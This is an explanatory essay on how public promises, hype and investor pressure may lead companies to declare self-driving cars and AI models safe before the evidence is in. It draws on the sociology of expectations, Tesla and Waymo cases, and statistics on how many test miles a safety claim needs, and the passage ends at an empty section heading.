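# How hype and investor expectations affect when AI systems are declared safe and released

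## Safety claims, release decisions and the argument in outline

Companies that build self-driving cars and large AI models often announce when a system will be ready long before anyone can know whether it will be safe. They use those announcements to raise money, hire staff and take orders. Later, someone inside the company has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release. Sociologists, financial economists and safety engineers have each studied part of what happens between the announcement and the decision. All of their work bears on whether a company declares its system safe when it has the evidence or when the promised date arrives.

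### Safety claims

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. Some safety claims are explicit, as in a published report. Others are implied by the release itself. A company that sends a self-driving car onto a public street with no one inside shows that it considers the risk acceptable, whatever it puts in writing.

A claim that an AI system is safe allows for some risk of harm. In the car industry, "safety" means the absence of unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) contrasts this definition with the everyday word, which it calls an "open signifier" because people give it different meanings and may not notice that they disagree. United Nations and European Union rules on automated vehicles also use the technical meaning and take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk, according to *A Review of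 Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Some AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular deployment.

Whether a car is safe "for a stated use" depends heavily on how much that use requires of the human driver. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 is ordinary driving, and Level 1 covers single aids such as adaptive cruise control. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. At Level 3 the human may look away, in limited conditions, until an alert sounds. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback inside set conditions, such as one mapped city in fair weather, and a Level 5 car would need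 none anywhere. The biggest step is from supervised to unsupervised driving, because evidence that a car is safe with an attentive driver does not show that it is safe with the driver asleep.

A safety claim describes the system as it is now. A forecast describes what will probably happen, and a forecaster can be wrong without breaking a commitment. A promise commits the speaker to making something happen, often by a certain date. A marketing slogan is meant to attract buyers and may contain no claim that anyone could check. Companies mix all four, sometimes on the same page.

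Tesla's use of the word "beta" is a hard case. Software makers normally use the word for an unfinished version that they give to users for testing, but Tesla applied it to Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that it was already selling to the public. The label looks like the opposite of a safety claim. In July 2016, Germany's vehicle regulator told a newspaper that it would not authorise the function if "beta" meant incomplete software, as the car site Jalopnik reported in *Elon Musk*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered on social media that he had chosen the word so that drivers would not get comfortable.

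Ten days later, in a longer account titled *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) wrote that Autopilot was "not beta software in any normal sense of the word", because every release went through extensive internal validation before it reached customers. He explicitly claimed that, when used correctly, it was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. He also forecast that regulators around the world would want something like 6 billion miles of driving before they approved true self-driving. Tesla's cars were then adding just over 3 million miles a day, so accumulating 6 billion would take about five and a half years if the fleet didn't grow. Musk promised that Tesla would drop the beta label once Autopilot was roughly ten times safer than the average US vehicle, and he promoted the idea of cars that earn money while their owners are at work. The post ends with a notice that remarks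 about future products are forward-looking statements. US securities law gives such statements, which concern plans and results, limited protection from lawsuits.

The "beta" label warned drivers that the company's safety claim covered attentive use only. It came with a second, stricter standard (ten times safer), which applied to the label and not to the release. "Beta" therefore did not mean that the company had yet to declare the system safe.

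Product names raise a similar problem. The California DMV ruled that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The ruling in effect treats a brand name as a statement about what a car can do. Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its sales licence by changing its wording, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). The system, which is Level 2, is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla has gone to court over the ruling, heise online reports in *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

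### Release decisions

A release decision is a decision to let the public or customers use a system, or to remove a safeguard such as a human monitor. Taking the attendant out of a robotaxi is a release decision even if the car has driven the same streets for years.

In textbook risk management, an organisation releases a system only after finding its risk acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, analyses the risk and compares the two. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. If companies followed this sequence strictly, a promised release date could affect how hard they worked but not when they declared the risk acceptable.

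The most detailed public description of a real release process comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo's staff review before each release, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The person responsible for each method writes a report. A committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. Each approval covers one configuration of hardware and software for one kind of service. The board also decides which weather and roads to include, how gradually to update the fleet, how many miles to allow and how to spread those miles between cities. A company under pressure to meet a release date can therefore approve a small release instead of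 a full one.

AI laboratories publish frontier safety frameworks, which are rules that link dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards and release decisions. A typical rule sets a threshold for how much help a model could give to someone making a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers apply such thresholds inconsistently. For some, including Meta, crossing a threshold leads to an outcome such as "do not release", while Anthropic and OpenAI use a series of thresholds that each bring in stricter safety and security standards. The frameworks often include no safety margin for testing errors. They also vary in what they cover before release. This matters because laboratories often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use. Internal use alone is not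 a release decision in the sense used above.

### Expectations, hype and money

Sociologists of technology use "expectation" to mean a shared statement about a technology's future that people act on now, rather than a private belief. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, point out that influential expectations are always shared between actors and usually contain a script, a set of roles for developers, users and others. "Robotaxis will be common by the end of the decade" becomes an expectation of this kind when, because of it, an investor funds a factory and a city planner leaves out a car park.

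Such statements can be performative, meaning that they help bring about or otherwise change what they describe. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies write about the future, describes how a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to be fulfilled. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) say expectations are especially important before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet demonstrated its practical value and the developer still has to keep investment coming. Evidence about a new system's safety is also most limited during this period.

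Hype is a rise in public expectations beyond what present evidence supports. Scholars disagree about how much blame the word should carry. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, treats hype in science as a harmful kind of exaggeration and holds that calling something hype involves a value judgement. Pollock and Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, argue against dismissing hype as noise because so much of the digital economy now depends on it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) stresses who spreads hype (investors, consultants, journalists and influencers as well as founders) and who gains from it. The definition used here does not depend on motive, so a sincere founder can produce hype. It also refers only to present evidence, so a technology that is hyped now may still work well ten years later.

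Expectations reach a company's managers partly through money, commonly by way of analyst forecasts, private funding rounds and stock-market listings. Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast a company's sales and profits, and sometimes its product launches, and investors judge the actual results against the average forecast. In a private funding round, an unlisted company sells new shares to venture capital funds or other large investors at a negotiated price, which puts a value on the whole firm. The next round goes better if the company has something new to show. A stock-market listing lets anyone buy shares, including retail investors, who are individuals investing their own money. The company then has a share price that changes every trading day and a duty to report results on a schedule. The timing of forecasts, funding rounds and financial reports has no natural connection to the progress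 of testing.

### Four dates

Separating four dates makes it easier to judge whether evidence or expectation drove a safety claim. The promised date is the one the company gave for the system to be safe or released. The evidence date is when the evidence needed for the claim became available. The claim date is when the company declared the system safe, and the release date is when it released the system.

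A hypothetical company builds driverless shuttle buses for airports. In January it tells investors that its buses will run without an attendant by 31 December. Its engineers have already written that they first need 500,000 test miles with an attendant aboard and no more than five interventions to prevent a crash. There are two versions of what happens next, with the same promise and the same evidence in each.

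| | Promised date | Evidence date | Claim date | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence decides | 31 December | 10 March | 20 March | 1 April |
| Expectation decides | 31 December | 10 March | 18 December | 28 December |

In the first row, the company misses its deadline by three months and makes the safety claim after the evidence is in. In the second, it meets the deadline it promised investors and makes the claim nearly twelve weeks before the test miles are complete. The order of the dates in the second row shows that the evidence did not determine the timing. It does not quite prove that the promise did, since a rival's launch in the same week could have had the same effect. To prove that, one would have to know whether the date of the claim would have been different if the company had promised 30 June instead, with the same testing.

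Real cases are messier in at least two ways. If the engineers finish on 1 December and the company makes its claim on the 18th, ahead of the deadline, the promise may just have been a good forecast. Or the managers might cut the requirement in November to 300,000 miles, which the buses have already driven. The evidence date would then move earlier, and the record would show no problem. So it matters whether the company fixed its standard beforehand and kept to it. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. That is the right precaution, but their paper omits the numbers, so an outsider cannot check them.

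### The argument

The argument that expectations pull safety claims forward runs as follows.

1. Public promises about a technology become obligations. This was the central claim of Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, and sociologists call the process the promise-requirement cycle.
2. The standard for "safe" leaves room for judgement. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that its industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy.
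3. Investors reward visible progress and penalise delay.
4. Supporters, meaning a company's fans and small shareholders, amplify both the promises and the investors' rewards and penalties.
5. Safety claims therefore tend to come earlier than the evidence alone would put them.

The first, third and fourth premises describe pressure. The second describes the discretion that allows pressure to affect safety claims, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If a fixed public number defined "safe", a company running late could only reach the number or miss the date. The conclusion describes a tendency, so many claims may still come on time or late. It does not imply that a system released early is dangerous, only that the company did not yet know whether it was safe. It also does not require anyone to lie. Missed deadlines seem at first to count against the conclusion, because a company that lets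 a promised date pass has not based its decision on that date. A finding that investors punish accidents more than they punish delay would also count against it.

### Rival explanations

Early safety claims could have other causes, and four of them need testing alongside the argument. They leave somewhat different traces.

Developers may be sincerely optimistic. Engineers who have watched a system improve every month may believe, whether or not investors are listening, that the evidence of its safety is already good enough or soon will be. If so, their private forecasts should be as optimistic as their public ones, and their errors should be unrelated to the timing of funding rounds.

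Competition between firms could also lead to early safety claims and releases. A company that fears losing a market to a rival has a reason to move early even if it has made no promises. If competition is the cause, the dates of the company's safety claims should follow the rival's launches more closely than its own announcements.

Early release may bring benefits. In 2016, Musk wrote that it would be "morally reprehensible" to hold back a system that already made driving safer merely for fear of bad press or legal liability. On this view, people die while a company waits for more evidence, so an early safety claim can be the right one. The argument depends on whether the system is in fact safer than the alternative, and it would apply equally to a company with no deadline.

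Finally, some things can only be learned from use. Tesla's plan in the same post relied on what Musk called fleet learning, in which cars already on the road supply data for improving the software. Waymo's researchers likewise expect observations after deployment to test their earlier estimates. If a company releases a system to learn from its use, some of the evidence will by design arrive after release, and one would expect a small first release, close monitoring and a readiness to pull the system back. The company would have little reason to start with its whole fleet in the last week of a quarter.

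## How public promises become obligations

In everyday speech, the first premise of the argument is true almost by definition, since someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat takes on a duty to do it. Sociologists of technology often use "promise" more loosely to mean potential, as in "a promising field", which need not commit anyone to anything. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) describes a Twitter quarrel over this difference. The researcher David Keith had said that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, would be cheap and technically easy, and the sociologist Jack Stilgoe cited this as a "promise". Keith answered that he wasn't sure what promise he was supposed to be making. The writer Oliver Morton objected that the word implies a moral lapse if the statement turns out to be wrong.

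A company that says "Our cars will drive without a human by the end of next year" is making both a prediction and a commitment it can break. "Self-driving cars will save lives" is a promise only in the loose sense, because it predicts a benefit without committing anyone in particular to deliver it. The sociology of expectations explains how other people's responses to even this loose kind of promise can come to bind people.

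### From promise to requirement

Van Lente developed the idea in three cases of different sizes. He first followed a single research project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations shaped the project's agenda and also protected it. He then studied membrane technology (advanced filters for liquids and gases), where a community formed around something that might one day exist. Last, he studied the worldwide race for high-definition television. He argued that people turned promises into requirements at each level.

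The hypothetical airport shuttle company has promised to run buses without an attendant by 31 December. The promise attracts attention and money. The money creates what sociologists call a protected space, here a project with a budget and staff that doesn't yet have to cover its costs. Other people then adjust their plans. An airport stops recruiting bus drivers, a supplier orders parts, and a rival starts its own programme for fear of being left behind. By autumn the airport is demanding what the company promised, because it will have too few drivers in January. If the company falls short, it can revise its promise, and the cycle begins again.

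In their 1998 account of membrane technology, Van Lente and Arie Rip described how participants in the field adjusted their plans. Participants wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan's research programmes contained and how far Californian companies had got. They took each other's efforts as proof that the technology was real, which gave them more reason to join in. One interviewee counted the sociologists' own study as evidence, reasoning that the field must deserve attention if a university researcher was writing its history.

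Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argue that expectations build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". These obligations bind customers as well as developers. An airport that has stopped recruiting drivers because it expects driverless buses also has a stake in the buses being declared ready, so it may be less inclined to ask for another 200,000 test miles.

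Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing in complexity at a geometric rate, is the standard example of a promise that came true because people acted on it. Van Lente called it a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip makers believed it and kept paying for the research that made it true. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) warn against reading too much into that phrase, because it suggests that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it. The phrase also leaves out the physical world and newcomers who may upset everyone's plans.

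Deciding whether an AI system is safe also takes more judgement than measuring a chip's complexity. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, so a manufacturer under pressure to double the number must actually do so.

Pollock and Williams borrow more precise terms from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied how financial models affect the markets they describe. Some theories have little observable effect when people use them, while others make a difference. A few bring about what they describe, as Moore's law did. Others make the world less like their description, which MacKenzie calls counter-performativity. A safety claim could become more true by putting more cars on the road, since engineers may then find and fix faults sooner. It could also become less true if it persuades drivers of a supervised system to stop watching the road.

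### How a release comes to look necessary

Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. Legitimacy comes from tying the technology to a problem people already care about, preferably an urgent one. Credibility comes from the promiser's record and allies, and above all from specialists willing to back the claim. To illustrate the appeal to legitimacy, Joly cites a 2004 speech in which a US Commerce Department official said nanotechnology might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see, and concluded that trying to halt it would be unethical. Musk made the same kind of appeal when he said that holding back Autopilot would be "morally reprehensible", although he was defending a product already on sale.

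Joly then describes how a promise about one of several options attracts money and effort, and becomes a requirement and eventually a necessity. By then the other options have declined for lack of support. Joly's example is farming, where investment in genetically modified crops locked out ecological methods that might have brought wide benefits. The same process can make it harder to delay a release. If driverless buses are delayed until March, an airport that has let its drivers go may have to suspend the service, while one that has kept them can wait.

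Joly also notices that promoters tell two stories about the same technology. They tell investors and patent offices that it is brand new and will change society. When people worry about the risks, they say it is nothing unusual, since farmers have been altering the genes of crops for thousands of years. Joly's main concern is that this inconsistency breeds distrust. The novelty that attracts investors can also weaken later safety claims more directly, because the more novel a system really is, the less anyone can infer about its risks from older ones.

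Technologies can develop without this sequence. Joly points to open-source software, which its users largely build for themselves, and calls the general approach "collective experimentation". He concedes that it is slow and loosely coordinated. After looking at four past promises, Joly and Le Renard (2021) suggest basing future promises on experiments of this kind.

None of these steps requires bad faith. Beckert (2013) notes in *Imagined futures* that people making economic decisions often can't calculate what will happen, particularly when something new is involved. They act on "fictional expectations", which are mental pictures of a future state together with beliefs about what will lead to it. He doesn't mean that these expectations are fraudulent. He thinks it is a mistake to mock forecasters for being wrong, since the future can't be foreseen, and that it is more useful to ask what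 a forecast leads people to do now.

That advice is good for a sociologist but less reassuring to an airport that has let its drivers go. Beckert notes that rating agencies used the uncertainty of forecasts as an excuse after the 2008 financial crisis. They defended their failed ratings as mere "opinions", which helped them avoid legal liability. A technology company can get similar protection by giving investors a date and telling them not to rely on it in a small-print notice about forward-looking statements.

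### Who feels certain

Brown and Michael studied what happens to such hopes afterwards. Their main case was xenotransplantation, which means transplanting animal organs and tissue into people. In the early 1990s a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. In interviews around 2000, surgeons, researchers and officials all looked back on those years as naive. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed imminent. That promise influenced who would judge the risks. The regulatory committee included a transplant surgeon because of it, but had no neurologists, although work on animal cells for the brain might have needed them.

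The interviewees agreed that pig-organ transplants had fallen short of their promise, but they disagreed about what this meant for stem cells. A kidney surgeon blamed biology. He said that putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural, so stem cells would meet fewer obstacles. A biotechnology researcher blamed the need to raise money and expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles. Brown and Michael call this use of old hopes to argue about new ones "prospecting retrospects". It helps to explain how a field can survive a broken promise, because people who blame the particular technology have no reason to distrust the next promise.

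Brown and Michael found that the researchers closest to the laboratory were the most cautious, and they explain this with the "certainty trough", which MacKenzie proposed in a 1990 study of missile guidance. According to MacKenzie, uncertainty is high among the people who build and test a technology, because they have seen how messy the results are. It is lower among committed users one step away, who receive the results without seeing how messy they were. It is higher again among outsiders and competitors, who have other reasons to doubt.

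One objection is that scientists who start companies often sound very certain. Brown and Michael reply that such a scientist has two roles. As a researcher, she knows the doubts. As an entrepreneur, she uses her own findings to attract investment, and she can speak from the bottom of the "certainty trough", where perceived uncertainty is lowest, without feeling any contradiction.

In most large companies, the people who test a system report to managers, and the managers or a board decide whether it is safe to release. If MacKenzie's curve applies, the board will tend to be more confident than the test engineers, even if everyone reports honestly. This complicates the rival explanation that the company's optimism is sincere. A chief executive's private forecast could match the public one while the engineers forecast a date months later, so a fair test would also need the engineers' forecasts.

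Little evidence supports applying the curve here. Brown and Michael describe their interviews as a small snapshot and add that the trough changes over time, narrowing as users learn about the problems. A board that has lived through a serious accident may well be more cautious than its engineers.

They are more confident that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price straight away, while investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the losses from later failure. Once interest in a field fades, the entrepreneurs can move to a newer one. On this account, a promise may create obligations that the person who made it does not have to meet.

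### The business of forecasting

Research firms, like developers, make promises about technology. Pollock and Williams spent several years studying Gartner, a research firm that sells advice on information technology, and found that the influence of its forecasts varied widely.

When an English council was choosing a customer-management system, it asked Gartner about the supplier it liked best. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. The supplier replied that its product didn't fit any of Gartner's categories. A second analyst met the supplier and was impressed, but by then some of the council's staff had turned against the supplier, and the council dropped it. Gartner's categories had affected which suppliers could compete. Its rankings of suppliers are also influential, and the firm defends them hard. One analyst said a publication took 42 days to get through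 internal review.

Other forecasts had almost no consequences for Gartner when they failed, because nobody had relied on them much. At a conference attended by more than 200 people, an analyst reviewed his own old slides, including a 1996 prediction that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. He joked about another failed forecast, the audience laughed, and he moved on. Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose".

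Gartner's best-known product is the hype cycle, a curve it introduced in the 1990s to show how attention to a new technology changes over time. Excitement climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", then falls into a "trough of disillusionment". As the technology proves itself, attention rises again more steadily and levels off. Companies use the curve to decide when to invest.

Borup and colleagues found Gartner's hype cycle too general and too linear to account for the different ways technologies develop. Rip called it a folk theory, meaning one that people widely accept but nobody has systematically checked. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2025 paper by Belsunces Gonçalves, cites later work that judged the curve inaccurate and liable to mislead decision-makers. Pollock and Williams accept much of this criticism but think "folk theory" understates the work that goes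 into Gartner's products.

Brown and Michael argued that any account of a technology moving from early optimism to disappointment is circular, because observers take high hopes as a sign that the technology is young and then explain those hopes by its youth. Individual cases also fit the hype curve badly. The curve assumes a recovery, but one of their interviewees thought that the first phase of xenotransplantation was petering out and had no idea whether a second would follow. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells set off a real race to innovate as well as a race to make claims, and that the later disappointment affected some settings more than others, which a single curve can't show.

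van Lente, Spitters and Peine, in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, contrast the consultants' interest in locating a technology on the curve with the sociologists' interest in what expectations make people do. Joly's complaint is about the second of these. The curve presents disillusionment as a stage that every technology passes through, like adolescence, so nobody has to answer for the promises that caused it. A company that misses a release date can say that its industry is in the trough, which sounds much better than saying that it promised something it couldn't deliver.

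### Distant promises and dated ones

Some promises never disappoint because nobody can say when they should be fulfilled. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which are nearly impossible to check in the present, whereas ordinary hype is about a product or breakthrough and is usually short-lived. The paper's example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Researchers disagree about what "general" means, and the paper argues that this vagueness helps fundraising because different investors can each see what they want in it. It draws on the account of technology bubbles by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who also stress the role of uncertainty in attracting investment.

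The paper collects forecasts by the heads and founders of AI companies. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026, or much later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030.

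Belsunces Gonçalves says that these dates keep moving later, and that they often shift with funding cycles and competition. The list doesn't support the first claim, since Legg's date is still ahead and Amodei's earliest date is sooner than Legg's. Testing the second would require comparing each forecast with the funding rounds of the time, which the paper doesn't do. Its point about whether the forecasts can be checked is stronger. "As early as 2026, or much later" is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but almost no result would prove it wrong. AGI may still arrive on any of these dates, since a promise that can't be checked isn't necessarily false.

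A company can make such a promise checkable. The same paper cites reports that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to treat AGI as achieved when it generated at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could verify that, but it would not establish whether the system was safe.

A company that promises driverless buses by 31 December has specified a system, a use and a date, so everyone will know the next day whether it kept the promise. The pressure to claim that the system is safe should therefore be greatest in the weeks before the deadline. A promise of AGI at some point gives a company no particular reason to declare a given model safe in a given week, but it may add to the pressure indirectly. Joly observes that broad promises are not tested while the narrower promises beneath them are, and that when the narrower ones fail, the broad promise can suffer too. When gene therapy disappointed,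 public authorities as well as academics began to question the promise of biotechnology in general. A laboratory that has raised money on a distant goal has a similar reason to keep its next product on schedule.

### What would count against the theory

The usual account of how promises become requirements fits nearly any outcome. If the shuttle company releases on time, the promise bound it. If it announces a new date, the cycle has repeated. If it gives up, the protected space was too weak. Pollock and Williams similarly complain that sociologists can mostly tell successful expectations from failed ones only in hindsight, and they don't claim that their own classification can predict which forecasts will come true. Detailed case studies like van Lente's can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often or how strongly it operates.

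Making predictions from the theory requires specifying in advance which promises will bind. The work described above suggests that a promise binds when it has a date and a named promiser, when other people have spent money or given up alternatives because of it, and when those people can respond to a failure, such as by cancelling an order or refusing further funds. Under these conditions, safety claims should come closer to the promised date than the progress of testing would explain, and companies should more often relax their requirements as the date approaches. Otherwise, neither effect should appear.

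The theory would be weaker if companies with binding promises declared their systems safe no sooner than companies with similar systems and test results but no public date. It would also be weaker if there were a record of companies keeping their requirements and missing the promised date when testing ran late. The informative cases are those in which testing fell behind, because a company that meets its date may simply have forecast it well.

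Missed promises are a problem for the theory that companies declare AI systems safe too early in order to keep their word. Borup and colleagues hold that people who make promises can be "held to future account", and Nik Brown warned in 2003 that failed expectations can ruin the reputation of a whole field. Yet Tesla has let several dates for self-driving pass and remained one of the world's most valuable carmakers. If a company can miss a date with little consequence and announce another, it has little need to declare a system safe early to meet the first one. The theory is more plausible for promises that someone can enforce. If a company has repeatedly missed dates with little consequence and still declares a system safe too early, the explanation probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in a rival's launch.

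## How much evidence a claim of safety needs

A company that is behind on testing can still declare its system safe on the promised date if the standard for "safe" is loose enough. For countable events, such as road deaths and injuries, we can calculate the minimum amount of evidence a safety claim needs.

### Counting events

Suppose a driverless fleet has covered n miles without a death. A dangerous fleet could do this by luck. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. Statisticians usually rule out values of r that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher than that, the fleet would have had a better than 95% chance of at least one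 death by now.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. To cover that distance, 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015. By the same formula, that record ruled out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

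Safety claims about more common events require far fewer miles of driving. The last column below shows how far a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to prove an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
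| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The event-free test, which requires 275 million miles without a death, is hard to pass even for a good system. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would fail 95% of the time. A fleet ten times safer would still fail about one time in four.

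The hypothetical shuttle company wanted 500,000 test miles before removing its attendants. Even if nobody were injured, those miles would rule out only injury rates above 600 per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the human rate. Interventions happen more often than injuries, so the company has a good reason to count them instead, but someone then has to judge whether each intervention prevented a crash.

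### After a crash or a software update

One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. A fleet that has its first death after 270 million miles therefore needs to drive another 165 million without a second death. Strictly, it needs even more, because a company that keeps extending a test until it passes gives itself extra chances to pass by luck.

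Software updates cause a different problem, because the formula holds only if r stays the same, and an update may change it. On the strictest view, the mile count goes back to zero with every new version. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and even at that pace it would have to keep its software unchanged for well over a year to reach 275 million.

Restarting the test mileage from zero after an update is too strict if the update only fixes the windscreen wipers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests asking how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence, since nobody would build a car without taking precautions first. Suppose the engineers think there is a 90% chance that their car has a tenth of the human death rate and a 10% chance that it has three times the human rate. After 100 million miles without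 a death, the chance that the car is the dangerous one falls to about 0.5%. If they had started at 50–50, it would fall only to about 4%.

This is more realistic than treating the car as a complete unknown, but it means an optimistic team needs fewer miles to reach the same conclusion. If hype has raised the team's starting confidence, the evidence will look sufficient sooner. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

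Waymo says its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This doesn't show that the fleet has matched human drivers on deaths, even though the total is close to the benchmark of 275 million death-free miles. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so its total is not a count of death-free miles, and many software versions drove those miles. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of US road and vehicle, while Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas it serves.

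The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths. Waymo's figures imply roughly 180 crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Nearly all of this evidence arrived after Waymo had begun carrying passengers without a driver. Any company that relies on counting deaths will not have enough evidence until long after release, however patient it is. So a gap between release and evidence doesn't prove that a company rushed. It is more useful to ask whether the company collected the evidence it could have had before release.

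### Claiming safety sooner

A company can also make a safety claim sooner, without more test driving, by changing what it claims. The most defensible change is to limit the claim to a smaller area. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) pointed out that test miles support a comparison with human drivers only if both face the same range and frequency of conditions. A company that has tested its cars in sunny suburbs can reasonably claim that they are safe there. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts make a similar point about Waymo's record, which comes entirely from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance.

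Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. It can cover weather and time of day as well as place. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on 50 anonymous interviews with developers, researchers and others in North America and Europe. One developer said their company had defined its domain very well but that the details were "a bit proprietary". Without those details, outsiders can't tell what the safety claim covers. The head of a start-up that had openly limited its system to motorways said investors "seemed to think I was admitting that my engineering team wasn't good". This is one person's account, but it suggests that investors may penalise companies for making an early claim in the most honest way, by stating its limits.

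A second method is to choose an easier comparison group. Waymo compares its crash record with that of all drivers in the same areas, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It explains that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a government estimate, are never reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have an advantage, with about 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. For a company with a smaller lead, such a choice could determine whether it has any advantage.

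How crashes are counted matters just as much. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles. Waymo correctly uses the second kind of rate, because its own figure counts each of its vehicles that crashes. A company that confused the two could make its cars look almost twice as safe or as dangerous as they are. The required level of confidence is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million death-free miles would be enough instead of 275 million.

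Someone must also decide which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and, according to police, threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's rules would count a death like this one because they include crashes in which another party touches its vehicle, regardless of fault. A rule that counted only crashes the software caused would exclude it. Either rule is reasonable if the company also applies it to human drivers and chooses it before seeing the results.

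A claim that a "supervised" system is safe covers the person supervising it as well as the software. In *Seeing Like a Tesla*, Stilgoe (2017) describes a test drive in Denver where the dashboard displayed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel while the Tesla representative said he could let go. He remained legally responsible for a car that was steering itself. In May 2016 Joshua Brown had died in Florida when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a lorry. His hands had been off the wheel for most of the journey. Stilgoe reports in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that when the crash became public, Tesla described Autopilot as "in a public beta phase". A warning assigns responsibility to drivers without ensuring that they pay attention. Crash statistics for supervised cars, including Tesla's, measure the human and the software together.

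A company can also move the human monitor out of sight. Tennant and Stilgoe found that some firms that took drivers out of their test cars used remote operators or had staff follow in a second car. People in the industry joked that you could recognise a driverless car by the two people in the front. Interviewees described other kinds of help that "autonomous" cars relied on, such as a team of 100 people in India who labelled sensor data for maps. One said that a car could stop dead if a storm had moved a traffic light from its mapped position.

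Remote staff and good maps may well make a service safer, and there is nothing wrong with using them, but a company has to mention them in any safety claim that relies on them. "Safe without a driver" may mean "safe while the mobile network works and an operator is free", and someone needs to test that condition before the company doubles its fleet. Most of the interviews took place while the industry was publicly retreating from its early hype, so the interviewees may have been more pessimistic than they would be now that Waymo operates on a much larger scale.

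### Arguing instead of counting

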